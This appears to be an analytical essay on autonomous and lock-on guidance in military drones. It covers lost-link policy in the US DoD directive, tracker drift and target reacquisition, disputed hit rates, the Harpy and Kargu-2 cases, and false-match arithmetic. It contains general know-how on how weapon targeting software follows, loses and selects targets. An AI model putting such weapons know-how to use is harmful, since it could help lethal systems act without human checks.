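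The SBU's description doesn't specify what the AI did. The software may have flown each drone to a stored coordinate where a bomber was parked. It may have used the camera to find the particular aircraft a planner had marked, or it may have searched the airfield for anything shaped like a bomber and picked one. Only the last would clearly make the drone an autonomous weapon in the ICRC's sense. Some press reports described developers training recognition software on old Soviet bombers in a Ukrainian museum, but this doesn't show how the drones selected aircraft during the attack.

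The published videos are of limited help here because a drone that has completely lost its link sends no pictures. Most of the footage therefore comes from drones that people could still see through and probably control. The SBU has not said publicly how many drones switched to the fallback, and no independent investigator has been able to check its account against the drones' software.

Even if the SBU's account is accurate, the attack was an easy test of unattended strikes. The trucks stopped within a few kilometres of the bases. A drone flying at 60 km/h covers 6 km in six minutes, so little could change on the airfield after launch. The targets were large aircraft parked in the open on military bases. The same fallback over a town, or after a flight of several hours, would put civilians at much greater risk.

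### The lost-communications clause in US policy

The US Department of Defense used to have an explicit rule about lost links for semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the department's Directive 3000.09, required designers of such weapons on uncrewed platforms to plan for degraded or lost communications. In that event, the weapon was not allowed to select and attack targets "that have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator".

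This rule was aimed at drones that wait for an operator to choose a target while the link works, but select targets automatically when it fails. A drone that lost its link could still continue towards a vehicle its operator had already marked or a target a planner had chosen.

The department amended the directive in 2017, but only to update titles and references. The new version it issued in January 2023, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), omits the sentence on lost communications. The omission attracted little notice. In the department's news article *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) wrote that the core of the policy "remains unchanged". Scharre (2023), who had led the group that drafted the original, went through the new text paragraph by paragraph in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* without mentioning the missing sentence, but that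 commentary covered only the most significant changes.

Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticises the removal of a phrase about "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". That phrase concerned an enemy taking over the weapon, which is a different problem from a failed radio link.

Dropping the sentence makes less practical difference than it first appears. Under the 2012 version, three senior officials could still allow a drone that broke the rule by approving it before development and again before fielding. The 2023 version has a similar result because it exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review only if the weapon has no mode in which it is intended to act autonomously. A drone built to start searching for targets after losing its link has such a mode, so it normally needs approval.

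The two versions differ more when a fault causes a weapon that has lost its link to choose new targets. The 2012 sentence required designers to prevent this, whether or not anyone intended it. The 2023 exemption depends on what the weapon is intended to do. The 2023 version's general rules on testing and robustness still apply to faults, and its definition of "failure" includes degraded communications, but it no longer mentions this danger specifically.

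The 2023 version also requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator. With the link down, the drone can't get that input, so it has to end the attack. But a lost link alone doesn't trigger the rule if the drone is still inside the intended area and time. Scharre notes that the limit on area is new, since the 2012 version mentioned only time.

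Communications also matter more under the 2023 version because it widened an exemption. Both versions exempt some defensive autonomous weapons from senior review if an operator supervises them and can intervene. The 2012 exemption covered the defence of crewed bases and vehicles, where, in Scharre's reading, people would be close enough to shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The 2023 exemption also covers weapons far from the people supervising them. If the link to such a weapon fails, there may be nobody nearby to switch it off. The old sentence would not have solved this, because it applied only to semi-autonomous weapons.

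Fibre-optic drones may fall outside the directive. Both versions exclude munitions that an operator guides manually, such as wire-guided munitions. An FPV drone that a pilot steers through a fibre all the way to impact seems to fit this exclusion. The exclusion is harder to apply if the drone can continue by itself after the fibre breaks.

The department did not revise the text in 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), updated on 26 March, lists the January 2023 version as the most recent. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, that ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending on 24 July. If the department met the deadline, a new text replaced the 2023 version by 3 September.

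Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the speed of the rewrite. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or left commanders and operators less able to exercise judgement over the use of force. According to the Congressional Research Service, the law requires the defence secretary to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and to explain the reasons for it.

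Just Security describes weapons that can already operate fully autonomously but that armed forces field as semi-autonomous. Only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous, so a rule about lost links would be especially useful for them. An operator can follow such a policy while the link works, but once the link fails, the drone follows its stored instructions. The restriction therefore has to be in the software before take-off.

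## Locking on to a target the operator has chosen

When a hand-flown FPV drone loses its radio link in the last seconds of an attack, it usually crashes short of the target. Lock-on guidance lets the drone continue without the link. An operator marks an object in the camera picture, software finds that object again in each new frame, and the autopilot steers towards it. Unlike a drone flying to preset coordinates, a drone with lock-on guidance can hit a moving target, such as a truck driving away.

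The ICRC's view is that lock-on guidance alone does not make a weapon autonomous. This makes sense as long as the drone strikes the object a person marked, but sometimes it fails to do so.

### What the operator does and what the software does

The Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics makes Underdog, a module that attaches to other manufacturers' drones. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a test of it on farmland in western Ukraine. The pilot flew an unarmed quadcopter by hand until its camera showed a black car less than a mile away, then placed a square cursor over the car and selected "pixel lock", the company's name for lock-on. With the pilot's hands off the controls, the drone dived at the moving car, and the pilot took over again just in time to avoid hitting it. They repeated this for half an hour, and the driver never managed to evade the drone.

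Kateryna Bondar, a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), saw a similar product in use while researching *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (CSIS, March 2025). The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law showed how a pilot could hand over control with one switch. One algorithm then followed a truck in the picture while another flew the drone, and a neural network kept redrawing the truck's outline.

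The tracking software generally stores how the marked patch of the picture looks. In each new frame, it searches near the last position for the patch that matches best. If that patch is left of centre, the software commands a left turn, which the autopilot's control loops carry out.

None of this requires the software to identify the object. According to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), the Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone made of foam and plywood, follows contrast and motion in the picture without classifying its target. With a drone like this, the operator alone has to judge what the object is and whether attacking it would be lawful.

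The operator makes those judgements when marking the object, and developers have been moving that moment further from the impact. Early Underdog modules could lock on from 400 metres, and by summer 2025 the range had reached 2,000 metres. At 31 m/s, roughly the top speed that The New York Times gives for small multicopters, the flight after lock-on takes:

400 m ÷ 31 m/s = 13 seconds

2,000 m ÷ 31 m/s = 65 seconds

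The operator also sees less detail from further away. If a camera has a 90-degree field of view and 1,000 pixels across the picture, then at 500 metres the picture covers a strip of ground 1,000 metres wide, and a six-metre truck is six pixels long. At 2,000 metres the truck is less than two pixels long, and enlarging the picture adds no detail without a better lens or sensor. Stepanenko (2025), in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, written for the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research organisation, reports that one Ukrainian manufacturer said in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Software may still be able to follow a patch that is too blurred for anyone to identify. Crews often have better pictures from a separate reconnaissance drone, and they then base their decision more on those pictures than on the attacking drone's view.

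### How a lock goes wrong

NORDA's test was easy by wartime standards. The car was the only vehicle the software had to follow, it moved slowly in daylight, and no trees or power lines got in the way.

Tracking software has to keep updating its record of how the target looks, because a truck that covers a few pixels at first looks different when it fills half the picture. Each update can take in a little of the background. If the truck passes close to another one, the record may gradually shift to describe the second truck, and the software will follow that one without registering an error. A developer can make the software update less often, but then it is more likely to lose the truck when the truck turns and shows a different side.

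Stepanenko describes combat footage, published in January 2024, of a Russian Lancet loitering munition that locked on to an armoured vehicle, veered off at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The tracker may have shifted from the vehicle to the debris, but a steering fault could look the same on film. Hitting debris does little harm, but on a busy street the same error could send the drone into a passing car.

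A target can also disappear behind a building or under trees. The software might then abort the attack, send the drone on to where the target was last visible, or watch for the target to reappear. This last option, called reacquisition, can lead the drone to a different vehicle that appears where the target was expected.

An attack can become wrong after the operator has chosen the target, even if the tracking works perfectly. The crew of an armoured vehicle may climb out with their hands up, or an ambulance may stop beside it. Neither event makes the vehicle look much different, so the software keeps the drone on course. Somebody has to notice the change and call off the attack, which requires a working link to the drone.

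An operator who still has a link to the drone can abort an attack very late. A reporter for WhoWhatWhy watched an operator test The Fourth Law's system by locking on to an old Lada, then aborting the dive just before impact so the car could be used again.

The New York Times also describes an attack on the occupied village of Borysivka in which the drone lost its link during the dive and still hit the wall of the targeted building. A Ukrainian pilot and navigator were looking for a Russian drone team that had apparently moved into some abandoned warehouses. They checked a building against a digital map, locked on and released a Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Another drone was filming the scene, so if a civilian had walked out of the building during the dive, the crew might have been able to watch but could not have stopped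 the attack.

### When following a target becomes choosing one

While the marked object stays in view and the software keeps tracking it, the software is not choosing a target in any useful sense. If the tracking shifts to a neighbouring object, the drone hits something nobody chose, but this is a malfunction. Reacquisition is harder to classify, because the software has lost the object and has to determine which of the things now in view, if any, is the one the operator marked.

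Suppose a truck moving at 10 m/s disappears behind a row of houses. It may drive on, turn or stop, so after *t* seconds it could be anywhere within 10 × *t* metres of where it vanished. Suppose also that the area contains 20 similar trucks per square kilometre, scattered at random. The average number of other trucks within that distance is 20 multiplied by the area of the circle in square kilometres:

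| Time out of sight | Distance the truck may have covered | Other similar trucks within that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 50 m | 0.2 |
| 10 seconds | 100 m | 0.6 |
| 60 seconds | 600 m | 23 |

If the chosen truck disappears behind houses and a truck comes out five seconds later, it is probably the one the operator chose. But if a minute has passed and the software attacks the best match in the area, it is doing much the same thing as a quadcopter sent out to hunt for trucks.

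The result also depends on how close a match the developer requires. A small camera may be unable to tell apart two trucks of the same model and colour. If the developer sets a strict standard, many drones will find no match and miss, while a loose standard produces more hits, some of them on the wrong truck. If the standard is loose enough, the record of the marked truck becomes a target profile, even though the operator meant to select one vehicle.

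Software that loses its target and then hits the wrong truck may have made a new decision about what to hit, even if one could also call it a mistake in carrying out the operator's choice. A soldier who loses sight of a fleeing enemy and then shoots somebody in a similar coat has made a mistake, but has also made a new decision about whom to shoot, and had a duty to check before firing. If software makes the equivalent decision after the link has dropped, no person checks. Reacquiring a target after it spends a second or two behind a tree seems close enough to following it, but reacquiring one after a long gap, or in traffic, is better called selection. Whether a particular drone is following or selecting depends on how long its software may search and how close a match it needs, and manufacturers have little reason to publish either setting.

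Software can also choose the exact point of impact. Bondar's 2025 study describes VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian lock-on system that lets the pilot nudge the drone towards a tank's thinnest armour while the link lasts. Without a link, the drone will probably hit the tank, but not necessarily at a particular spot. Ukrainian operators accept a "reasonable impact radius". The point of impact on a tank makes little difference to bystanders, but it can matter in a block of flats, where soldiers may be on one floor and a family on another. If an operator marks a group of parked vehicles and lets the software pick one, the software is also choosing the target.

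The software may already have influenced the operator's choice. Pilots told The New York Times that the Bumblebee's software draws green squares around possible targets, including foot soldiers and vehicles, often before the pilots have spotted them. The pilot still decides, but may look less carefully at anything without a square around it. According to CSIS, another Ukrainian kit, ZIR, can detect a target and lock on to it automatically from a kilometre away, and can identify infantry and civilian cars, among other things. This is lock-on guidance with a display that helps the operator if a person has to confirm the lock, but without that step the same kit would turn the drone into an autonomous weapon. A later CSIS paper, *Defining Autonomy*, argues that governments should treat target-selection software as a weapon system in its own right, wherever it runs.

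### How many drones have it

Ukraine began buying drones with AI features in quantity in 2024, when it ordered 10,000, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it bought that year. In June 2025, Stepanenko concluded that neither side was yet using such drones at scale. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested them for almost two years called the technology "raw", saying that it normally worked on fixed-wing drones but that quadcopters had trouble following moving targets.

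By the end of 2025, NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 Underdog modules to front-line units, according to The New York Times. Ukraine's forces expected to receive 3 million FPV drones that year, according to Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine* (2025), so NORDA's modules would have been enough for fewer than 2% of them. The share of drones with lock-on guidance was higher, because The Fourth Law and others were selling similar products. But The New York Times found that drones under full human control were far more common and caused most battlefield wounds.

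The use of drones that can finish an attack after jamming has cut the link was still growing in 2026, according to an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment in 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), a news report from August. Ukraine also uses lock-on guidance in interceptors, small drones that destroy other drones in the air. In a New York Times article that JL (2026) reposted in June, Maria Varenikova reported dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type drones since the previous November.

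Bondar reports that every mass-produced version of Russia's Molniya has basic AI functions as standard. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 version in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 Lancets. Price helps explain the difference, since a basic Molniya initially cost around $300 and a Lancet costs about $50,000. The launch figures don't show how often the software did the final steering.

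Even for a single attack, it can be hard to tell whether software or a human pilot steered the drone to its target. The Lancet's manufacturer has said the weapon hit a fast Ukrainian naval drone, and one Lancet operator described an AI feature that "takes over and does the job" on the final approach. But Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of the strike told CSIS that the manoeuvres looked more like a human pilot's.

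### The claimed hit rates

Bondar (2025) makes the best-known claim, that autonomous guidance raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. The figures come from interviews, and people from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed with them. Kirichenko (2025), in the US Army War College's online journal, gives a smaller increase.

| Who supplied the figure | Without AI guidance | With AI guidance | Compared with what |
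|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian officers and companies, in interviews with CSIS | 10–20% | 70–80% | Drones without the guidance, but no matched group described |
| Kirichenko | 30–50% | About 80% | FPV drones before AI |
| The Bumblebee's sales pamphlet, quoted by The New York Times | Not given | Over 70% | Nothing |

Much of the disagreement is about how often drones succeed without the guidance. Front-line operators told CSIS that small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed on 10–15% of missions, but highly skilled pilots typically manage 30–50%. Kirichenko also starts from 30–50%. A rise to 75% is a fivefold improvement from 15% but less than a doubling from 40%. CSIS's summary, that strikes become three to four times more likely to succeed, holds only if ordinary drones succeed about 20% of the time, the top of its range.

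The figures may also measure different things. Suppose an army launches 100 drones without lock-on guidance and 100 with it, and only 40 in each group get within sight of a target. If the hand-flown drones hit 15 targets and the others hit 30, the guidance has doubled the hits. But comparing hits per launch for the first group (15%) with hits per lock for the second (75%) makes the improvement look fivefold. The Bumblebee pamphlet's figure is for direct hits "via autonomous terminal guidance", which could well leave out drones that never reached that stage.

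Better crews could also explain part of the difference. According to The New York Times, Schmidt's venture worked with some of Ukraine's best-managed units, which would probably have done better than average with any drone. Several of the people who supplied the figures also make or sell the equipment. None of these figures comes from a convincing trial, which would randomly give similar crews drones with or without lock-on guidance and count hits per launch.

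Ukrainian technicians working with AI-enhanced weapons told The New York Times that the weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than those under skilled human control. The guidance could still raise average accuracy a great deal, because many drones miss due to jamming or inexperienced pilots, and software can help with both. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day. Lock-on guidance therefore quite likely improves results for ordinary crews under jamming, but the size of the improvement remains uncertain.

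### The human choice and the chance to abort

Supporters of lock-on guidance argue that it leaves the important decision with a person. In an interview with Nover, in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, Bondar rejected the idea that Ukraine's battlefield already had "killer robots" in March 2025. A year later Bondar concluded that Russia had probably fielded one, the V2U, but that drone searches for its own targets. Soldiers have used similar lock-on guidance since the 1990s in the American Javelin anti-tank missile, which flies by itself to a target that a person locked on to before firing.

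Supporters can also argue that better guidance protects bystanders. If a drone succeeds with probability *p*, the average number of failures for each success is:

failures per success = (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

At a 15% hit rate, 5.7 drones fail for every one that succeeds, compared with 0.3 at 75%. CSIS similarly reports that crews need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Some failed drones come down with a live warhead in a place nobody chose, so having fewer failures near a village could save lives. But hit rates don't show who else was hurt, and an army that needs fewer drones per target may also attack more targets, including some closer to civilians.

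Critics are more concerned with what happens after the operator has marked the target. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, used public sources to study 24 loitering munitions. Manufacturers present most loitering munitions as requiring an operator to authorise each strike, watch through a two-way link and keep the ability to "wave off" the weapon if circumstances change. Bode and Watts argue that automated targeting may still have made human control over particular attacks "more nominal than meaningful", and that each new weapon sets a precedent for how little control is acceptable. They acknowledge that public sources reveal little about how operators use these weapons. Their argument is mainly about weapons whose sensors help to find targets, so it applies less directly to a drone that only follows a marked truck.

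The point about waving off an attack does apply directly, because nobody can call off a locked-on drone once its link has dropped. If the operator locks on 13 seconds before impact, the situation has little time to change. In 65 seconds, a person walking at a normal pace could cover about 90 metres and be standing next to the target when the drone arrives. As developers extend the range of lock-on guidance, they strengthen both the critics' argument and the case for keeping a link that works until impact.

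Fibre-optic control provides such a link, so an army can keep the chance to abort within the cable's reach. By September 2026, 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard were controlled this way, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). Lock-on guidance still appeals to armies because it avoids the cable's weight, as Bondar notes of the Molniya.

How much it matters that an operator who loses the link can no longer call off the attack also depends on the target. An interceptor chasing a Shahed over open country is attacking an aircraft with nobody on board, so there is seldom a reason to call it off. An attack on a truck may need to be called off because the crew surrenders or the truck turns out to be carrying wounded soldiers.

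The prediction that lock-on guidance will accustom armies to attacks completed without human control is harder to assess. The spread of fibre-optic drones counts against it, since it shows that armies will keep a pilot in control when that works better. The developers' plans support the prediction. The Fourth Law treats lock-on guidance as the first of five steps towards full autonomy, and the third is software that finds targets by itself. The company hopes that once the steps are combined, a pilot will only need to launch the drone and give it a waypoint. Peter Asaro, a philosopher and vice chair of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, told The New York Times that autonomous target selection is "a moral line that should not be crossed".

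## Loitering and searching for a target

Lock-on guidance helps only after an operator has found a target, and often no one has found one yet. A missile battery may switch on its radar for a minute at a time, or an army may expect a supply truck on a road sometime in the afternoon. A loitering drone can stay over the area until a target appears. Holding position is an ordinary autopilot function, so the important question is whether a person or software searches for the target.

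In the simplest case, a person watches the drone's video and decides whether to attack. According to Bode and Watts, the maker of the Polish Warmate says an operator assesses the target through a daylight or thermal camera before starting the attack.

Software can also search the video and propose targets, which an operator approves or rejects. If the operator doesn't answer, the drone doesn't attack. The value of the approval depends on what the operator can see and how long they have to look.

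A drone can also search for and attack a target without a person's approval. A person sends it to an area, and it attacks when a sensor reading matches its target profile. Only this kind of loitering makes the drone an autonomous weapon in the ICRC's sense, because the drone selects the target without a person.

| What happens during the wait | Who or what selects the target | Documented examples |
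|---|---|---|
| A person watches the video | The person | Warmate; Mini Harpy when it uses its camera |
| Software proposes targets and a person approves them | The person, from what the software has found | Drone 40 and Kargu-2, if their makers' assurances are right |
| A sensor reading matches a target profile | The software | Harpy; Chien Hsiang; Mini Harpy when it uses its radar receiver |

Most of these examples rest on manufacturers' descriptions collected in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023). The Israeli Mini Harpy appears twice. It can reportedly attack a radar with no human involvement, but an operator guides it by camera against a target that emits no signal. It therefore isn't always possible to tell from a weapon's name how it selects targets.

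### How Harpy picks a radar

Harpy is the clearest example of a weapon that selects its own target. Israel Aerospace Industries began work on it in the 1980s. Watts and Bode list China, India, South Korea and Turkey as users besides Israel.

In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), international law professor Aurel Sari describes what people and the Harpy drone each do in selecting a target. Before launch, people decide that active enemy radars are military objectives, store the signals of known air defence systems in a library, and set how closely a detected signal must match. They also choose the search area, but they don't need to know whether it contains a radar, or where. After launch, Harpy circles over the area and compares the radar signals it receives with the library. When it finds a match, it dives at the source.

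If the radar switches off, Harpy breaks off the attack and goes back to circling, but only because it has lost the signal. It would not break off the attack if an ambulance stopped beside the radar, because it has no camera and its receiver detects only radio signals.

With the Harpy, people choose a category of target and an area, and the weapon selects the individual radar, the place and the time. A newer version, Harpy NG, recognises a wider range of radar frequencies. If it can't find the radar its operator wanted, it can attack a secondary target or crash in a chosen area, depending on its programming. Taiwan has developed a similar weapon, the Chien Hsiang, and planned to build 104.

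Basic facts about Harpy are uncertain. The manufacturer says it can stay in the air for nine hours, while Brookings gives a search time of two and a half hours. Bode and Watts say it is unclear whether any army has fielded Harpy in its autonomous mode, and the manufacturer has also developed a datalink that lets an operator designate targets from a distance. Harpy is therefore good evidence of what a weapon can do, but much weaker evidence that armies have used one autonomously.

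### When a profile fits the wrong thing

Richard Moyes of Article 36 pointed out in 2019 that a commander using a shell or an ordinary bomb chooses where and when force will land, whereas a commander using a weapon like Harpy chooses *what* it will strike. The target profile has to describe the target in terms that a sensor can measure.

Like the ICRC's truck profile, most profiles cover some things their designers didn't want to hit. Moyes gives the example of a weapon that reacts to the heat of vehicle engines. A commander may want to destroy armoured vehicles, but buses have hot engines too. A narrower profile reduces this risk but makes the weapon miss more real targets, such as an armoured vehicle under a camouflage net. A strict matching standard in lock-on guidance has the same drawback.

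Harpy largely avoids this problem because very few civilian objects emit the signals of an air defence radar. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, made this point in an interview with The Verge, reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. A child walking down the street will not be carrying a powerful radar, but image recognition software might mistake the child for a soldier. But Harpy's profile covers only the radar, so the weapon can't detect whether an army has parked that radar next to a school.

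Cameras widen the gap between what a sensor detects and the facts that matter in law. Sari describes the Israeli SPICE-250, a guided bomb rather than a drone, which compares the view from its camera with learned features of a type of target. Shape and heat serve as proxies for legally relevant facts, such as whether an army is using the vehicle. People can establish in advance that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives, but that doesn't settle whether the object in the camera picture is a launcher or, in Sari's example, an ice-cream van.

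### What Bode and Watts found in 24 loitering munitions

Harpy is an old weapon with an unusually narrow use. Bode and Watts compiled their catalogue to find out how closely newer loitering munitions resemble it, drawing on brochures, press releases, news reports, existing databases and social media. Where they could, they started with material from manufacturers and defence ministries, and native speakers helped with the Chinese and Russian weapons.

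The 24 weapons come from ten countries; eight are from Israel and four from the United States. Bode and Watts looked for weapons from both established and newer producers and for weapons that had been used in combat, but they also included several that never entered service. They left out improvised drones and Iranian models such as the Shahed-136. The totals therefore describe these 24 weapons and can't be used to estimate percentages for all loitering munitions.

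| Feature | Weapons out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Some automated navigation | 24 |
| Advertising that mentions use in populated areas | 18 |
| Can carry a fragmentation warhead for use against people | 14 |
| Appears to have software that recognises targets or objects | At least 8 |

Most manufacturers say that an operator approves each strike, but Bode and Watts conclude that the weapons appear to have a "latent capability" to identify, select and strike targets without further human intervention. They do not claim to know whether armies use this capability.

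The eight weapons with recognition software are the best evidence for that conclusion. They include the American Switchblade 300 and 600, the Russian KUB-BLA, the Australian Drone 40 and the Turkish Alpagu and Kargu-2. But to attack autonomously, the software must also be able to start the attack without approval, and a brochure seldom shows whether it can. DefendTex, which makes Drone 40, has promised that its systems will never attack without human authorisation. The head of AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade, has said that the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today".

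In a later article for the ICRC's law and policy blog, Bode and Watts describe these 14 weapons as having "anti-personnel target profiles". The catalogue shows only that they can carry warheads suited to attacking people. An operator watching the video can aim such a warhead at a soldier without any software that recognises human beings.

Manufacturers' claims can mislead because companies have a reason to exaggerate what their products can do when selling them, and to play it down when regulators or journalists ask questions. The maker of the Warmate advertises a "fully autonomous attack mode", but the mode works "on selected target[s]" by following them in the video. Elbit Systems calls its SkyStriker "fully autonomous" and, in the same sentence, says that it strikes "operator-designated targets". Both descriptions fit lock-on guidance.

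There is also very little public information about some weapons. Taiwan publishes few specifications because of its conflict with China, and almost nothing was available on the American Phoenix Ghost before 2022. Even an accurate brochure can't show how soldiers use a weapon, because that depends on their orders.

Since 2023, the evidence has improved for drones that propose targets to an operator, such as the Bumblebee in Ukraine. Russia's V2U is the most important new example of a drone that searches for targets on its own. If Bondar is right that Russia has probably fielded it, an army is now using a small, expendable drone that selects targets by camera. But in August 2026 Sari still chose Harpy and the SPICE-250 to illustrate how fielded weapons select targets.

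### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 shows how hard it is to establish that a drone has selected its own target in combat. It is a seven-kilogram quadcopter made by the Turkish company STM, with a range of 10 km and a battery life of half an hour. In 2021, news outlets around the world reported, based on two paragraphs in a 548-page document, that it might have been the first drone to hunt down people by itself.

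The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) was monitoring an arms embargo during the country's civil war, in which Turkey supported the internationally recognised government against forces loyal to the general Khalifa Haftar. On 27 March 2020 the government announced an offensive. The panel wrote that combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" then "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops. It added that the autonomous weapons could attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

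The word "find" suggests that the panel thought these weapons searched for their own targets. But the panel did not say how it reached this conclusion, and it left four important questions unanswered.

It did not establish which weapon carried out any particular attack. Because of the "or", its sentence would be true even if remotely piloted combat drones had done all the hunting. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer, pointed out at the time that the government's forces were also firing howitzers and rocket launchers.

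It also did not establish that a Kargu-2 attacked in an autonomous mode. A drone that needs no data link may be searching for a target, flying to stored coordinates, or finishing an attack on something an operator has marked. STM's 2018 promotional video advertised the ability to "fire-and-forget through entry of the target coordinates", which means a person chooses where to send the weapon. The video also showed the drone detecting a parked pick-up truck and then hitting it.

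The panel did not say that the Kargu-2 killed anyone. Many readers thought it had, because the second paragraph mentions "significant casualties", but that phrase follows a sentence about Haftar's Pantsir air defence systems and most naturally refers to them. Crew members may well have died, but the panel doesn't say so or identify the weapon that hit them. Even The Verge's careful article applied the phrase to Haftar's forces as a whole, and Brookings linked it to the attack on the convoy.

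The date is also uncertain. News reports usually placed the attack in March 2020, when the government announced its offensive, but the panel gave no date for the attacks on retreating troops. Its table of embargo violations lists the Kargu-2 as identified on 27 May and a Harpy as identified about seven weeks earlier. The Harpy's ability to choose its own targets is much better documented, and it was apparently in Libya too, but the public argument was about the Kargu-2.

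The passage attracted wide attention only after Kallenborn and the journalist David Hambling wrote about it, according to UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*. Kallenborn wrote that if "anyone was killed in an autonomous attack", it would probably be a historic first. On 29 May, Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opened by stating as fact that a drone able to select its own targets had attacked soldiers, then added "if confirmed" in the next sentence. On 1 June, an NPR story carried by KPBS (2021) pointed out that the panel had not explicitly said that such a weapon killed anyone.

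Other news stories were less careful. Live Science added "with no human input" to its headline, *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya*. The Daily Star's *New era of robot war may be underway unnoticed* reported that the UN had described drones programmed in "autonomous mode", a phrase that appears in neither paragraph. The United Nations declined to comment, according to Maria Cramer's New York Times article *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters*. By 10 June the lawyer Hitoshi Nasu was again explaining, in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), that the panel had not said for certain that unsupervised weapons had killed people.

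STM's chief executive denied that the Kargu-2 could select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button, and said that the drone used AI mostly for navigation, but also to tell apart people, animals and vehicles. Before the controversy, STM had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" and deep learning. Afterwards, its brochures described strikes carried out entirely by the operator. Bode and Watts think STM most likely changed the wording without changing the drone.

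That seems plausible, but it doesn't show which description was accurate. The earlier one helped STM sell drones, and the later one helped protect its reputation. Kallenborn argued in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021) that the Kargu-2 certainly can attack autonomously, but that it is unclear whether an operator in Libya chose to use it that way against people. Even the claim that it can attack autonomously relies heavily on STM's old advertising.

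There is good evidence that Turkey supplied the Kargu-2. One may have attacked people without human approval, but nobody has publicly shown it. Wreckage alone could not prove it because, as Kallenborn told The Verge, "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually." An investigator would need records from the drone's software or a truthful account from its operator.

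### Why time and area matter

Suppose that a drone like this does search for vehicles by itself. How often it picks the wrong one depends on its software, but also on how much ground it covers. A drone that searches a strip 0.4 km wide at 100 km/h for half an hour covers:

0.4 km × 100 km/h × 0.5 h = 20 km²

The other inputs are illustrative and don't describe any real weapon. Each square kilometre contains five civilian vehicles that look similar to the target, and the software wrongly identifies 2% of them as targets. The area also contains three real targets, and the software finds each one 80% of the time.

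false matches = 20 × 5 × 0.02 = 2

true matches = 3 × 0.8 = 2.4

share of matches that are false = 2 ÷ (2 + 2.4) = 45%

Even with an error rate of only 2%, nearly half the matches are wrong because the drone passes over 100 civilian vehicles and only three targets. An expendable drone can attack just once, so in practice only the first match matters. If the vehicles are scattered at random, the first match has about a 40% chance of being a civilian vehicle. This is slightly below the 45% of all matches that are wrong, because a search with four or five potential false matches still ends in only one attack.

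Now suppose that the army knows that all three targets are in a particular 2 km². The drone can search this in three minutes, and it passes over only ten similar civilian vehicles:

false matches = 2 × 5 × 0.02 = 0.2

share of matches that are false = 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 2.4) = 8%

Reducing the search area to a tenth cuts false matches as much as reducing the software's error rate from 2% to 0.2%. A commander can reduce the area with a map, but improving the software that much may take years of engineering.

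| Search | False matches | True matches | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km², one pass | 2 | 2.4 | 45% |
| 2 km² containing all three targets, one pass | 0.2 | 2.4 | 8% |
| 2 km² picked at random from the 20, one pass | 0.2 | 0.24 | 45% |
| 2 km² containing all three targets, ten passes | Up to 1.8 | Up to 3 | Up to 38% |

The third row shows that searching a smaller area lowers the share of false matches only if somebody knows where the targets are. If the commander picks the 2 km² at random, the expected numbers of targets and civilian vehicles fall in the same proportion, so the share of false matches stays at 45%. If all three targets have already driven away, every match is false.

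The last row shows the separate effect of time. A drone that circles over the same 2 km² for half an hour checks each vehicle ten times. If each check has an independent 2% chance of error, the drone will wrongly match an average of 1.8 of the ten civilian vehicles at least once. But a truck that looks harmless on one pass will probably look harmless on the next, so the checks aren't independent, and the share of matches that are false should lie between 8% and 38%. This calculation ignores new vehicles that can drive into the area.

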